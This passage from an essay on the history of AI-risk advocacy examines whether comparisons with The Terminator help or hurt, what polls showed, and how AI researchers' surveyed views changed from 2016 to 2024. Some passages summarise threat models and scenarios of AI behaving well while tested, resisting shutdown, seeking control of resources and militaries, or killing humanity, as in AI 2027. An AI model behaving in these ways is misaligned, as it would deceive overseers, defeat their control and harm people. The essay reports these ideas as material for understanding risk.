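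This focus on simple, testable problems was partly tact, but it also reflected a reasonable view of how to do science. Researchers could test whether a simulated robot breaks vases, but they had no superintelligence to experiment on. The approach assumes that solutions for weak systems will carry over to strong ones, which is doubtful for at least one kind of danger. Bostrom warned about systems that would understand they were being tested and behave well until it no longer suited them, and a cleaning robot has no such understanding.

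### Correcting the picture

Meanwhile, others confronted the film image directly. In November 2014 the website Edge published a discussion called "The Myth of AI", in which several eminent contributors played down the danger. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) politely replied that some of them had misunderstood the standard case and probably hadn't had time to read *Superintelligence* yet.

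In his 2015 essay, Tegmark listed eight errors, starting with journalists who seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". To the objection that machines aren't malevolent, he answered that people don't hate ants either, but will flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Russell also addressed many common misconceptions in a public lecture in Cambridge that year.

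The institute turned Tegmark's points into an illustrated web page of myths about advanced AI. He joked there that the usual newspaper article, with its armed robot, was a handy summary of what AI researchers do *not* worry about, because it combined three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. He used a heat-seeking missile as an example of a machine that has a goal but no consciousness or malice.

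The page's corrections of the film are mostly accurate, but its claim about timing went further than the evidence supported. It described as a myth the idea that superintelligence was only years away and said it was at least decades off, although it also said that experts disagreed and nobody knew. The reassurance would have pleased the AI researchers who complained about hype.

Each of these corrections also reminded readers of the armed robot, because it had to mention the robot to deny the comparison. Russell avoided this by using the stories of the genie and King Midas. Neither he nor the institute seems to have tested which method worked better, and some writers have since argued that it was a mistake to reject the film comparison at all.

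### Baum's advice on persuading AI researchers

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to approach this more systematically in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He distinguished between extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, which push researchers to build safer AI whether or not they want to, and intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures, but Baum thought intrinsic ones mattered at least as much, because researchers who resent a rule will look for ways around it.

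AI researchers are more likely to listen to someone they regard as one of their own than to a famous outsider. They are also likely to respond better to a message that builds on what they already value, such as making systems that work well, than to one that treats their field as a threat. Baum drew on the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. People who think their work is good for the world will feel this discomfort when someone tells them it could end the world, and the easiest way to relieve it is to dismiss that person as a crank.

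This fits much of what happened. Russell had described the same defensiveness to GiveWell two years earlier, and Etzioni and Brooks replied to Musk and Hawking much as Baum would predict. But Baum had no data on AI researchers. He was applying findings from other groups, and one of his main recommendations was that somebody study the social psychology of AI research. His advice also leaves out the important possibility that some researchers rejected the message because they had thought about it and disagreed.

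### The price of caution

David Krueger objected to the softer approach almost at once. In the 2015 debate on his laboratory's mailing list, he wrote that the research priorities document "fails to convey a proper sense of urgency on the issue", and guessed that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He argued that if people understood the relevant topics as poorly as the document implied, asking for a little more research was the wrong conclusion. He wanted the field to refocus radically on these questions and thought political change mattered even more, because competition would reward whoever used powerful AI first.

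He was probably right about the motive. The document grew out of comments from people at the Puerto Rico meeting, who disagreed about a great deal, so a text they could all accept was bound to be mild. Krueger himself pointed out that it had "darker" passages, and quoted the one about systems that avoid being switched off, but these were easy to miss. Bengio had sent the list a critical article, whose author later added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

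The letter's broad wording had a second drawback, which grew with the number of signatures. Almost anyone could sign because the wording was designed not to require alarm about AI, so a signature was weak evidence of what the signer believed. Etzioni signed in January 2015, and by September 2016 he was arguing that experts saw no threat from superintelligence. Citing the letter's thousands of names as evidence of alarm therefore overstates how many signers were alarmed.

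A blunter letter might not have done better, because LeCun and Bengio would probably have refused to sign it and Krueger's bluntness had mostly earned him mockery. The softer language also described some real work. A student who came to the subject through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and never thought about extinction could still find a way to stop systems from exploiting flaws in their objectives. The danger was that such students would choose whichever problems were easiest to publish on, leaving nobody to work on the ones that appear only in very capable machines.

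The Future of Life Institute itself gave up the mild approach. In 2023 it published a letter calling for an immediate pause in the most advanced AI research. Aguirre, who helped to draft the letter, explained the change of mood since Puerto Rico by saying that in 2015 there had been no "giant companies competing with one another". In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That statement has over 134,000 signatures on the institute's website, compared with 11,251 for the 2015 letter, though this time the institute invited the general public to sign.

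## Was it a mistake to reject the comparison with The Terminator?

Most people who spoke publicly about AI risk denied that it was like *The Terminator*, as the Future of Life Institute did on its page of myths. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the Hollywood version "a cartoon fear". In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked Kelsey Piper, who often wrote about AI risk, whether it was "for real". She replied that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject.

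Skluug's 2022 post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* makes the fullest case for accepting the comparison. Skluug quotes both conversations and would have told Yglesias, "Yes. That is for real."

### The argument for saying yes

Apart from the time travel, which Skluug set aside, *The Terminator* is about a machine that attacks people because they might stop it, not because it hates them. The mistake Piper and Harris were correcting is therefore not in the films. Skluug suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI villain compares humanity to a plague.

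Denying the likeness can also confuse people. Someone who is told that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears about machines wiping out humanity, may wonder if they misunderstood or if the speaker is hiding something. Skluug thought people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. If so, avoiding the film's name doesn't help, because the warning still involves extermination by AI.

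An article in Vox shows how the wish to avoid comparisons with *The Terminator* can lead to errors. Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film but would be "creepier", and described two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence because it helps them achieve their goals. Matthews took this to mean influence over people, through persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, including control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misreading had produced the article's theme or the theme had produced the misreading.

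Skluug also thought that rejecting the comparison missed an opportunity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet's collision with Jupiter, followed by the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with lasting support from both American parties for work on asteroids. But Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this for other risks, and the asteroid programme had the advantage of a real collision that astronomers had watched.

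Skluug originally called the usual denial of the comparison "fundamentally dishonest", arguing that advocates chose their answer for its effect on listeners. After readers objected, skluug conceded that this was too idealistic, because people can reasonably disagree about whether one thing is "like" another, and a first conversation leaves little time for qualifications. Skluug also explained that advocates needn't bring up the film themselves; the argument was that listeners would notice the resemblance anyway.

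### The argument for saying no

A speaker who says "yes, like *The Terminator*" has to consider how people remember the film, which may differ from the film Cameron made. Piper and Harris explained ideas for a living, and both associated it with malice. Many listeners would probably do the same, and could then easily reply that machines don't feel hatred. LeCun and Etzioni had given the press much the same answer.

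That reply is somewhat weaker for today's AI than it was for Omohundro's chess robot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, including many stories about AI rebelling against humanity. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (dated 26 January 2026 in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*) suggests that these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. Fiction might even lead a model to adopt the personality of an "evil mastermind" who enjoys power for its own sake. Amodei presents this as one possibility among several. If he is right, advocates can still say that AI doesn't need to be malicious to be dangerous, but they can no longer be sure that it won't act like a film villain.

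The film's robots make the comparison harder to defend. Several of skluug's readers complained that they make armed androids seem like the danger, so people might think they could stay safe by not building any. The films also spend hours showing humans winning fights against machines and only a few minutes on how Skynet escaped control. Skluug accepted that the films barely portray superintelligence, and thought "worse than Terminator" was the accurate description.

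A recent opinion piece shows how the image of a war can affect an argument. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026), a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey wrote that AI was unlikely to launch "a Hollywood-style war", since people could cut its power, cooling or network connection. Skynet's operators try something similar in *Terminator 2* and fail. He said that people should worry most about incomplete systems pursuing narrow objectives, and used Bostrom's paperclips as his example. He accepted much of the argument that advocates were trying to separate from the film, even though he rejected the film's scenario.

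People in the US defence bureaucracy also use popular culture to explain what is at stake in military AI, according to a summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. Picturing a war of Terminators may hide the duller uses that will matter sooner, such as processing data and helping commanders make decisions.

The remaining objection is that the comparison could put off experts. One reader told skluug that busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and that engineers and policy staff, who were already sceptical, would be particularly quick to dismiss anything that sounded like a film. They might also conclude that the speaker had got the idea from the film. Skluug answered that solving the problem might eventually require public money on the scale of green energy subsidies, and that voters would need an explanation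 they could follow. But skluug acknowledged that public concern about climate change came after scientists had reached a consensus, so advocates may have to win over the experts first.

### Campaigning against "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision, mostly accepted the comparison with science fiction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wants a treaty against these weapons. Its members varied in their language. Human Rights Watch called its 2012 report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, while the British group Article 36 asked governments that year to "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots". The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, embraced the films in 2014 with articles titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

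Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading campaigners and attended important events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She did so because scholars often asserted that popular culture influences policy but rarely checked by observing anyone. The campaigners had reason to worry about how they sounded. ICDS (2018), an Estonian security think tank, published an article claiming, with slight exaggeration, that all security researchers are science fiction fans but had long been "squeamish" about admitting it for fear of not seeming serious.

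Opponents of a ban accused the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Soon after the campaign began, Carpenter tested this with questions in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. She reported in openDemocracy that 55 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 53 per cent supported the campaign. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly opposed" to the weapons.

Support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was about the same whether the question used that name or described "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had. But she found that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage.

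The name didn't deter governments either. Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in May 2014, and the Wall Street Journal covered the meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the subtitle of *Terminator 2*. But the campaign's subject was much less speculative than superintelligence. Armed drones already existed, and diplomats had negotiated bans on other weapons.

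### What films do to opinion

LeCun has said that films like *The Terminator* conditioned people to believe in a threat from AI. Carpenter and Kevin Young tested a related claim about weapons in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered just before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, which reminded them of the films, and the other half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's opinions.

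Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

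These results count against the idea that a word or a reminder can frighten the public. They are less relevant to LeCun's claim, which concerns decades of exposure. Almost every American adult already knew about the Terminator, so the half who answered the film questions later had also been exposed to fiction. The link with heavy viewing is also hard to interpret, because people choose what they watch, and fans may differ from everyone else in other ways. The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence that films influenced them, since the order of the questions didn't depend on their tastes.

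Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether pictures of AI affect support for it. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Participants also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither. They then saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly robots, film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films) or no picture. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 0 to 4.

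The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains with the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful message. The average for everyone who read only the warning was 2.41. So there is no sign that the Terminator made people laugh off the warning, and it may have made the warning slightly more effective. The effects were small, though, and Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, so their results don't show whether people who saw the Terminator understood why AI might be dangerous.

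A little evidence supports skluug's view that advocates are talking to people who already have the film in mind. In a thesis based on news coverage and an experiment with students, Obozintsev concluded that killer robots and threatening computers in entertainment "provide a foundation" for how people understand AI. This finding doesn't establish whether advocates should build on that foundation or try to replace it.

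### Why specialists may react differently

These studies are a poor guide to how AI researchers would respond. The participants were members of the public or students, who could answer without risking their reputations. A machine learning researcher in 2014 who took an interest in something that sounded like *The Terminator* had to consider what colleagues would think, and an online survey can't measure that. Participants also gave their opinions straight away, whereas a researcher had to decide whether a long argument was worth reading, and Bryson, for example, skipped stories with Terminator pictures.

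Young and Carpenter did find that fiction seemed to affect devoted fans, and this might apply to AI specialists, many of whom are probably fans. Such fans might find the danger easy to imagine, but they might instead be especially keen to keep their hobby separate from serious work, as the security researchers were.

Specialists also tend to disagree about matters that the comparison can't settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into individual premises. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the disagreements that didn't follow from others. About 40 per cent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. Common optimistic arguments were that there is no credible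 path to superintelligence soon, and that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, but hearing that Skynet acted in self-defence wouldn't change the mind of someone who holds either of those views.

### Storytelling and plain speaking since 2025

Some people who worry about AI have started to use fiction deliberately. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. In one ending an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control. The story has no Skynet, and much of its detail is about computing power, security and how companies train AI.

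The story reached people whom technical papers rarely reach. Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times the next month that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Researchers were divided. Bengio recommended the scenario, but Ali Farhadi, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the newspaper that it didn't seem to be based on scientific evidence. Yudkowsky's old complaint that a novelist has to choose a single path also largely applies, even though the scenario has two endings.

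Amodei drew a different lesson from recent years. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks. A Lawfare commentary on AI policy later repeated his criticism approvingly.

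He was not writing about the early period, and he praised the many people who had thought soberly about AI risk for years. He also didn't name anyone or offer evidence that their language caused the backlash. His essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and takes a section heading from HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave", so he evidently doesn't object to every use of science fiction.

Zvi Mowshowitz called this account false in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by political and economic interests, and partly on people treating the lack of deaths so far as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. He agreed that advocates had made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but thought most advocates had been "extraordinarily restrained". He argued that nobody hears a warning given with too much restraint. He offered no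 more proof for his explanation than Amodei did.

Events later in 2026 give reason to doubt that wording mattered much. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days and that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thought the difference was mostly timing, since the public had turned against data centres that year, and popular posts also attract attention because they are popular. Viewing a post doesn't mean agreeing with it, but blunt language evidently didn't stop politicians from taking up the subject, only eight months after Amodei had described it as unpopular.

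### Which answer suits which audience

When members of the public ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, a qualified yes is probably the best answer. An advocate can say that, as in the film, people really might lose control of a machine more capable than they are, but that this could happen without robots or hatred, and people might not be able to fight back. This is accurate, and nothing in the surveys suggests it would put people off. A flat no is less accurate and doesn't explain why the danger sounds so familiar.

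An explanation that doesn't start with the film works better for AI researchers, such as Russell's example of a vacuum cleaner that tips out dirt to collect it again. Early on, the field badly needed people who could do technical work, so advocates had good reason to keep the Terminator out of their papers and talks. But they were wrong to claim that the film had nothing to do with the danger, because a researcher who watched it could see that this was false. Defence officials need a different correction, because they already take the film's weapons seriously and may overlook software that only advises people.

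However, advocates can't always choose their audience, since a machine learning researcher might hear the same podcast as a voter. An editor may also put a picture of a metal skull above even the most careful article. A qualified yes to the comparison works reasonably well for both researchers and voters, because advocates can concede the resemblance in a sentence and use the rest of their time to explain why a machine might resist being switched off.

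## How did AI researchers' opinions change after 2014?

Between 2016 and 2024, published AI researchers became much keener on safety research, and their forecasts for human-level AI moved nearly 20 years closer. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe changed much less. Some famous researchers changed their minds in public, and hundreds signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but only surveys can show how typical they were.

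Researchers can change their minds about how likely an AI disaster is, how urgent the problem is, or whether it is a respectable subject, without changing their minds about the other two. A researcher can think a disaster unlikely but worth studying, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, or fairly likely but too distant to work on yet. No large survey has included a question about whether AI risk is a respectable subject, so the nearest substitutes are questions about whether safety research deserves more priority and whether the problem is real.

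### The main series

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a series of surveys that began in 2016. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), her team contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied. This was a far better sample of the mainstream than the 29 highly cited authors who had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it came two years after *Superintelligence*, so the surveys can't show any change between 2014 and 2016.

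The survey reused the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide a probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

The second round, in summer 2022, surveyed researchers from the same two conferences with almost all the same questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It added a direct question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the October 2023 survey was extended to six publication venues and received 2,778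 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

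| Round | Replies | Extinction or disempowerment: median | Mean | Want more safety research | Even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | not asked | not asked | 48% | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 5% | 15.7% | slightly under 70% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 72% | 2042 |

The wording was constant enough to compare answers to the five-outcome question from 2016 to 2023 and to the direct question from 2022 on. In 2023 some respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI models, but it made no detectable difference to their answers. The move from two venues to six was a bigger change, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like everyone else.

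### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5 per cent probability. Even in 2016, when Ng was comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars, the typical respondent did not rule out catastrophe once such machines existed.

The median does not reflect some changes at the extremes. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 per cent chance rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of such an outcome at zero.

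Between 2022 and 2023 the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell instead, from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. A rise would have been less surprising, because ChatGPT and the statement on extinction both came out between the two surveys. Answers to the direct question about extinction showed almost no change, but only 149 people answered it in 2022, and their answers varied so much that the standard error on the average is nearly two percentage points. A small shift in either direction could therefore have gone unnoticed.

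In 2024 the median answer to the direct question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent answered 10 or more, depending on which of three versions of the extinction question they saw. In 2024, 51 per cent did so across the three versions together. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but far less than the doubled median suggests.

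The wording of a question affects the answers more than the year in which it is asked. In 2023, the average was 9 per cent when respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes and 16.2 per cent when they gave a single probability of extinction or disempowerment. A third version asked for the probability that the same catastrophe would happen because people could not control advanced AI. This should be less likely, since AI could also cause the catastrophe in other ways, but the average was 19.4 per cent. Different people answered the last two versions, but each group had hundreds of respondents, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

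Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They also warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. The researchers' answers are reasonable evidence that many of them take the possibility seriously, but a poor guide to how large the risk is.

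### Did worried people answer more often?

At least 79 per cent of the people invited to each round didn't reply. If people who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the surveys would exaggerate how common that worry is. A commenter called lilly raised this objection under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results. Lilly wrote that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 per cent, and suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI hadn't opened the survey.

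The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the non-response bias would have to be to distort the survey's result. He started from the roughly 40 per cent of respondents who gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10 per cent chance. If 200 of 1,100 researchers held that view, and 30 per cent of them replied but only 10 per cent of the other 900 did, the survey would get 60 replies from the first group and 90 from the second. It would report that 40 per cent of researchers were concerned when the true figure was 18 per cent. The overall response rate would be about 14 per cent, close to the real one, so the response rate alone can't rule this out.

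In general, if the survey finds a share *m* and concerned people are *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is

*m* / (*m* + *k* × (1 − *m*))

| How much likelier concerned people are to reply (*k*) | True share if the survey finds 40% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |

Christiano thought a threefold difference implausible, and even a twofold one would have surprised him. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little reason to base their decision to take part on their opinions about extinction. Those who started the survey answered nearly every question they saw. The largest differences the survey team could measure, such as the one between academics and people in industry, were around 1.5 times. It would be odd if an opinion loosely related to the advertised topic mattered more than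 somebody's job. He also thought the bias could be in the opposite direction, in which case the true figure might be 50 per cent.

Some further evidence supports his view. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50, which gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. People who would answer zero were evidently willing to reply too, since they made up a quarter of respondents in 2022.

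Lilly reasonably answered part of this by pointing out that the emails linked to earlier surveys, whose results on extinction had been in the news, and that some recipients would have recognised the series. When Grace asked why lilly believed that most researchers were unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, a much smaller and less random sample than the survey's. The survey could still be biased, even though lilly's evidence was weaker. Lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more, and Christiano agreed that this would be a good way to measure the effect. Grace replied that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

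*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how strong self-selection can be when people do know the topic. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' average in 2023. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience wasn't made up of AI researchers, the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed.

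A bias that was constant across rounds would distort the level of concern without creating a false trend. But the response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2024, and extinction had become a familiar topic by then, so the bias may have changed. This is another reason not to read much into a two-point rise. The latest round also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on.

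Christiano believed that most respondents had not thought hard about the question, and that their answers were closer to first reactions than to considered forecasts. He considered this a larger problem than who had replied.

### Is the subject worth studying?

Support for AI safety research rose far more than estimates of the danger. In 2016, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. By 2022 the figure was just under 70 per cent, and it has barely moved since. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and made advanced AI a subject of everyday conversation.

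A survey from autumn 2019 seems to narrow the date further, but it defined safety research differently. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, 17 per cent of those they contacted, and found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have more priority. The 2016 survey had defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and gave "long-term existential risks" as one example. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher with no interest in extinction could easily support that, so some of the apparent jump between 2016 and 2019 may come from the new description. The 2022 round went back to the original definition and still found much more support than in 2016, so support did rise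 over the whole period.

If anything, the figures understate the change. Respondents were asked about priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and the field grew a great deal after 2016, so those who asked for more in 2023 wanted an increase over a much larger amount.

However, the original definition also covered making AI systems easier to understand and proving that software works, so respondents who supported safety research did not necessarily support studying extinction. A closer measure is a question in which respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives, from *Of myths and moonshine*, and said whether it pointed to an important problem.

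Between 2016 and 2023, researchers became more willing to accept Russell's version of the core argument. In 2016, 34 per cent called the problem it describes important and another 5 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. The combined share rose from 39 per cent to 54 per cent in 2023. The published label for the second-highest answer is "important" in the first paper and "very important" in the later one, but the stronger label should have made people less likely to choose that answer. The share who thought the problem harder than others in AI also rose, from 33 to 57 per cent.

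Most AI researchers wanted more safety research, but they hadn't become more respectful of alarm in general. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify which people or which risks, and respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

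### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, then a fellow of a Cambridge programme on AI safety, tested whether ignorance might instead explain the lack of worry. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, or knew only the term.

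People who knew the safety literature were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

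His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship, who naturally knew the terms and took the risks seriously. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues gave the same warning about cause and effect when they found a similar pattern in 2023. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

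Field also ran an experiment in which he assigned each respondent one of four readings: Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, two warnings that were more dramatic, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though Russell's piece got the best reception. This is at most weak evidence that unfamiliarity wasn't the main obstacle, because each respondent read only one short passage and the groups were small.

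The science-fiction associations persisted. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, described the belief that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another compared the forecasts in one of the readings to Kurzweil's. Field mentioned *The Terminator* as a possible reason why experts didn't know the technical arguments, but didn't test this.

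Some of his respondents also considered AI risk a respectable concern without thinking it urgent. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

### Is it urgent?

In 2016, 63 per cent of the researchers who read Russell's argument said that working on the problem it described was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent said it was more valuable. By 2023 most thought the problem was important and hard, but they still didn't generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems.

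AI researchers worried more about other dangers. In 2024, 83 per cent said AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the other surveys, since a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something already happening.

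Researchers did come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved only a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier by 2023 and another five by 2024. This weakens Ng's argument that the problem was too remote to work on. The dates themselves depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave 2042 when asked about automating every task and 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Grace and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. But both dates moved earlier after 2022, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on the wording.

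Most researchers did not immediately favour slowing AI down when their forecasts moved to nearer dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. In December 2024 each answer got 34 per cent, although the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 per cent.

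A more recent survey suggests a larger shift. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The difference from 2024 may partly reflect the question asked, since a researcher could want to restrain those few systems and still welcome faster progress elsewhere. Still, the result is the first sign of majority support among researchers for slowing any part of the field, and it came at least four years after most of them had begun to say that safety research deserved more priority.

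## Did early alarm alienate researchers or win them over?

Early alarm about AI here means public warnings of catastrophe made before there was much technical work to do on it. These warnings may have made researchers more resistant to the subject (the alienation hypothesis), or they may have supplied the arguments and people that later prevailed (the persuasion hypothesis). They may also have had little effect, because researchers' opinions depended on what AI could do (the progress hypothesis).

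| | Who changes their mind | When | What they say changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Mostly people who never met the early advocates | Late, if at all | Anything except the advocates, whom they still resent |
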